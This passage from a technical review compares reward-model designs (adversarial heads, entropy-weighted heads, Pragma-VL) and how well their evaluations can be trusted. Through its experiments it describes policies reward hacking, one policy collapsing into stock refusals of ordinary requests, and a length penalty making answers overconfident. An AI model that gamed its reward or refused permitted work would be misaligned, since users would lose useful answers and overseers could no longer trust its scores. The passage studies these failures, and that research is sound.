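Another approach trains an auxiliary head to detect the unwanted signal and trains the shared features to make that head fail. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested this on Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset. Raters originally judged one set of prompts for helpfulness and a very different set for harmlessness, so the effect of the goal on preferences is hard to separate from the effect of the prompt type. To vary how often the two matched in the training data, they used an extended version of the dataset with synthetic labels for both goals on every pair.

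They compared three small networks, all of which read fixed features from Llama-3-8B:

- The plain model takes the goal as an extra input and has one output.
- The multi-head model has shared layers and a separate reward head for each goal.
- The adversarial model adds a third head, which tries to predict the goal from the shared features.

The adversarial model's third head minimises its own prediction loss, but the shared layers receive the gradient with its sign reversed. The loss weight k is therefore 1 for the head and −1 for the shared layers. The reversal is intended to remove information about the type of prompt from the features while keeping what matters for the reward.

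Each model trained on 30,000 pairs, with five random seeds. The table gives accuracy on pairs where the goal matches the prompt type, as in the original dataset, and on pairs where it doesn't:

| Training pairs that match | Test pairs | Plain | Multi-head | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Matched | 60.9 | 66.0 | 66.3 |
| 50% | Mismatched | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 |
| 80% | Matched | 63.7 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
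| 80% | Mismatched | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 |
| 90% | Matched | 64.2 | 67.9 | 68.4 |
| 90% | Mismatched | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 |
| 100% | Matched | 64.1 | 67.9 | 68.4 |
| 100% | Mismatched | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 |

The last two rows show accuracy giving the wrong impression. When all the training pairs matched, separate heads raised accuracy on familiar pairs by 3.8 points and lowered it on mismatched pairs by 1.1. The adversarial head widened both differences. A developer with just the original dataset would have seen only the gain.

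With 3,000 mismatched pairs in the training data (the 90% rows), the adversarial model did better than the plain one on both tests. As with the length shortcut, the extra head could help only when some examples in the data separated the goal from the prompt type. But Kobalczyk and van der Schaar didn't train any policies. They also kept the language model's features fixed, so the experiment doesn't show how a full network would adapt.

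Teaching a reward model directly to ignore a shortcut doesn't always help either. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, edited preferred answers to change their length, tone or formatting but not their main content. They used the edits to find training pairs on which the reward model relied too much on style, and gave those pairs less weight. With a four-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy across three benchmarks from 71.9 to 74.9. Adding an auxiliary preference loss on the edited answers lowered the average to 74.4 at a loss weight of 0.1 and 73.8 at 0.3. The drops are small, but they are consistent with an imperfect label. Simple rules made the edits, and some probably removed useful content.

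### Adding the auxiliary output to the reward

A developer who keeps an auxiliary head after training may add its output to the policy's reward, for example by using r + c · a, where r is the preference reward, a is the head's raw output and c is a chosen weight. Any answer that the head wrongly scores too high then gets extra reward. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies an answer's original probability by a factor proportional to exp((r + c · a)/β).

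If c = 0.5 and β = 0.5, and a phrase raises the raw output a of a "supported" head from 2 to 6, then adding c·a to the reward makes an answer with that phrase e⁴ ≈ 55 times as likely relative to others. If the developer uses the probability σ(a) in place of a, the phrase raises it only from 0.881 to 0.998, and the answer becomes 1.12 times as likely. Using the probability limits how much the policy can gain from an answer that the head already accepts.

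Adding a second score to the reward can harm the policy even when that score is exact. Lamparth and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on a reward minus a length penalty of λ points per 100 tokens, using four random seeds for each value of λ. Raising λ from 0 to 8 shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. With no penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at the starting model's level. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models favour more confident wording. The token count had no error for the policy to exploit, so the harm came from how the penalty interacted with the rest of the reward.

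When a model has many auxiliary heads, the developer also has to decide how much each one counts. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, trained ten heads, one for each safety rule, to predict ratings from a larger language model. Their method, ENCORE, gives head k the weight

w_k = exp(−H_k/2) / Σⱼ exp(−Hⱼ/2)

where H_k is the entropy of that rule's ratings in the training data, a measure of how evenly they spread over the possible values. A rule with an entropy of 1 gets 1.65 times the weight of a rule with an entropy of 2. The reason for the formula is that rules with more evenly spread ratings were worse at identifying the answer people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one safety dataset and −0.96 on another.

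On RewardBench's safety section, the scores were:

| Reward model | Harmless requests answered | Safety average |
|---|---|---|
| One head, preference loss | 60.0 | 82.7 |
| Ten heads, equal weights | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| Ten heads, learned weights | 73.6 | 86.0 |
| Ten heads, ENCORE | 72.4 | 88.5 |

The middle column covers harmless requests that contain alarming words, which also caused errors in the keyword-sensitive cost models. The ten-head models handled these requests better than the one-head model, but they were also trained on ratings that the one-head model was not. The comparison between ENCORE and equal weights is cleaner because both use the same heads. Most of that three-point gain came from one category, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%.

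Low entropy doesn't guarantee a reliable rule, though. A rule that rates every preferred answer 1 and every rejected answer 0 is perfectly accurate, yet its ratings have the highest entropy possible for two values. A rule that rates every answer 0.9 has zero entropy and gets the largest possible weight, but it doesn't distinguish better answers from worse ones. Li and colleagues consider constant ratings unlikely in practice. Their theorem about high-entropy rules doesn't show that entropy indicates reliability, because it assumes that such rules can't distinguish good answers from bad ones. They also didn't train a policy, which might produce answers that score well on the most heavily weighted rules for the wrong reasons.

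### Why one reward model taught a policy to refuse

*Pragma-VL*, which compares parallel, two-stage and single-head reward models, did train policies. GPT-4o rated answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and set the weight of each rating for a given prompt. All three reward models predict the resulting weighted score, and the policy is trained only on that score. The parallel model predicts it alongside the two ratings, the two-stage model computes it from its predicted ratings, and the single-head model predicts only the weighted score.

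The accuracy column below covers pairs whose weighted scores differed by at least 2 points. The win rates are against the starting model, and the last three columns come from two other safety benchmarks. All figures are percentages:

| Reward model | Preference accuracy | Helpfulness wins | Harmlessness wins | Useful answers | Safe answers | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 50.0 | 50.0 | 92.2 | 38.8 | 48.8 |
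| Parallel | 96.3 | 62.7 | 67.9 | 95.2 | 63.5 | 31.7 |
| Two-stage | 85.5 | 51.4 | 52.6 | 95.8 | 39.2 | 48.5 |
| Single-head | 79.1 | 13.9 | 29.1 | 46.7 | 41.9 | 37.3 |

Ranking the three models by accuracy gave the right order, but the size of the gaps gave little indication that a policy would collapse. The single-head model was only 6 points less accurate than the two-stage model, yet its policy was the one that collapsed into stock refusals. Someone who looked only at the last two columns would have thought this policy was safer than the starting model, because a refusal blocks an attack.

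Under GPT-4o's labelling instructions, an unexplained refusal scored 0 for harmlessness, on a scale from −2 to 2, and −1 for helpfulness. A thoughtful refusal could score the full 2 for harmlessness. The single-head model must therefore have overvalued stock refusals despite its training data.

It is harder to say that the missing heads were the cause, because the models differed in other ways:

- The single-head model never saw the separate ratings, so it had less information as well as fewer heads.
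- The two-stage model trained its final score with everything else frozen. That last step reads only the two predicted ratings and not the prompt, although the right balance between them depends on the prompt.
- To discourage reward hacking, the developers replaced 10 to 15% of the rejected answers in the preference pairs with formulaic outputs that came from a single-head model. They describe the data as identical for all three designs, but a single-head model had to exist before these examples did.
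- The parallel policy's results are the same as those of the full *Pragma-VL* system, which includes extra training on risky images before reinforcement learning. Without that stage, the parallel reward gave win rates of 58.5% and 65.1%. *Pragma-VL* doesn't make clear whether the other two policies had the extra training.

Even the lower figures for the parallel reward are better than the two-stage policy's, so the extra training doesn't explain the whole gap. But GPT-4o also judged the final answers, which favours the reward model that best reproduces GPT-4o's preferences.

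### How far to trust the judges

The clearest reports that extra outputs reduce reward hacking come from SMORM and GRM, which both measured it with a learned "gold" reward model trained on Unified-Feedback. The same collection supplied the prompts or preference pairs for many of the smaller reward models. The gold model can therefore show that a small reward model has overfitted its sample, but it is much worse at revealing a bias that runs through the whole collection, because it will have learned the same bias. GPT-4o evaluations also favoured the resulting policies, which makes it less likely that the improvement is purely an artefact of the gold model, but GPT-4o has its own biases.

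The benefit was also smaller when there was less reward hacking to prevent. This was the case with SMORM's stronger base model, and in the robot navigation experiment with human judges after a simple penalty had steadied the reward.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found that twelve reported better answers from the optimised policy without fully tracking whether other unwanted features had changed. None measured the policy's confidence. Lamparth and colleagues recommend running best-of-n or a short round of reinforcement learning from at least two different starting models, and reporting length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) alongside correctness. The choice of correctness test also matters, because in their length-penalty experiment accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change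 while accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 15 points.
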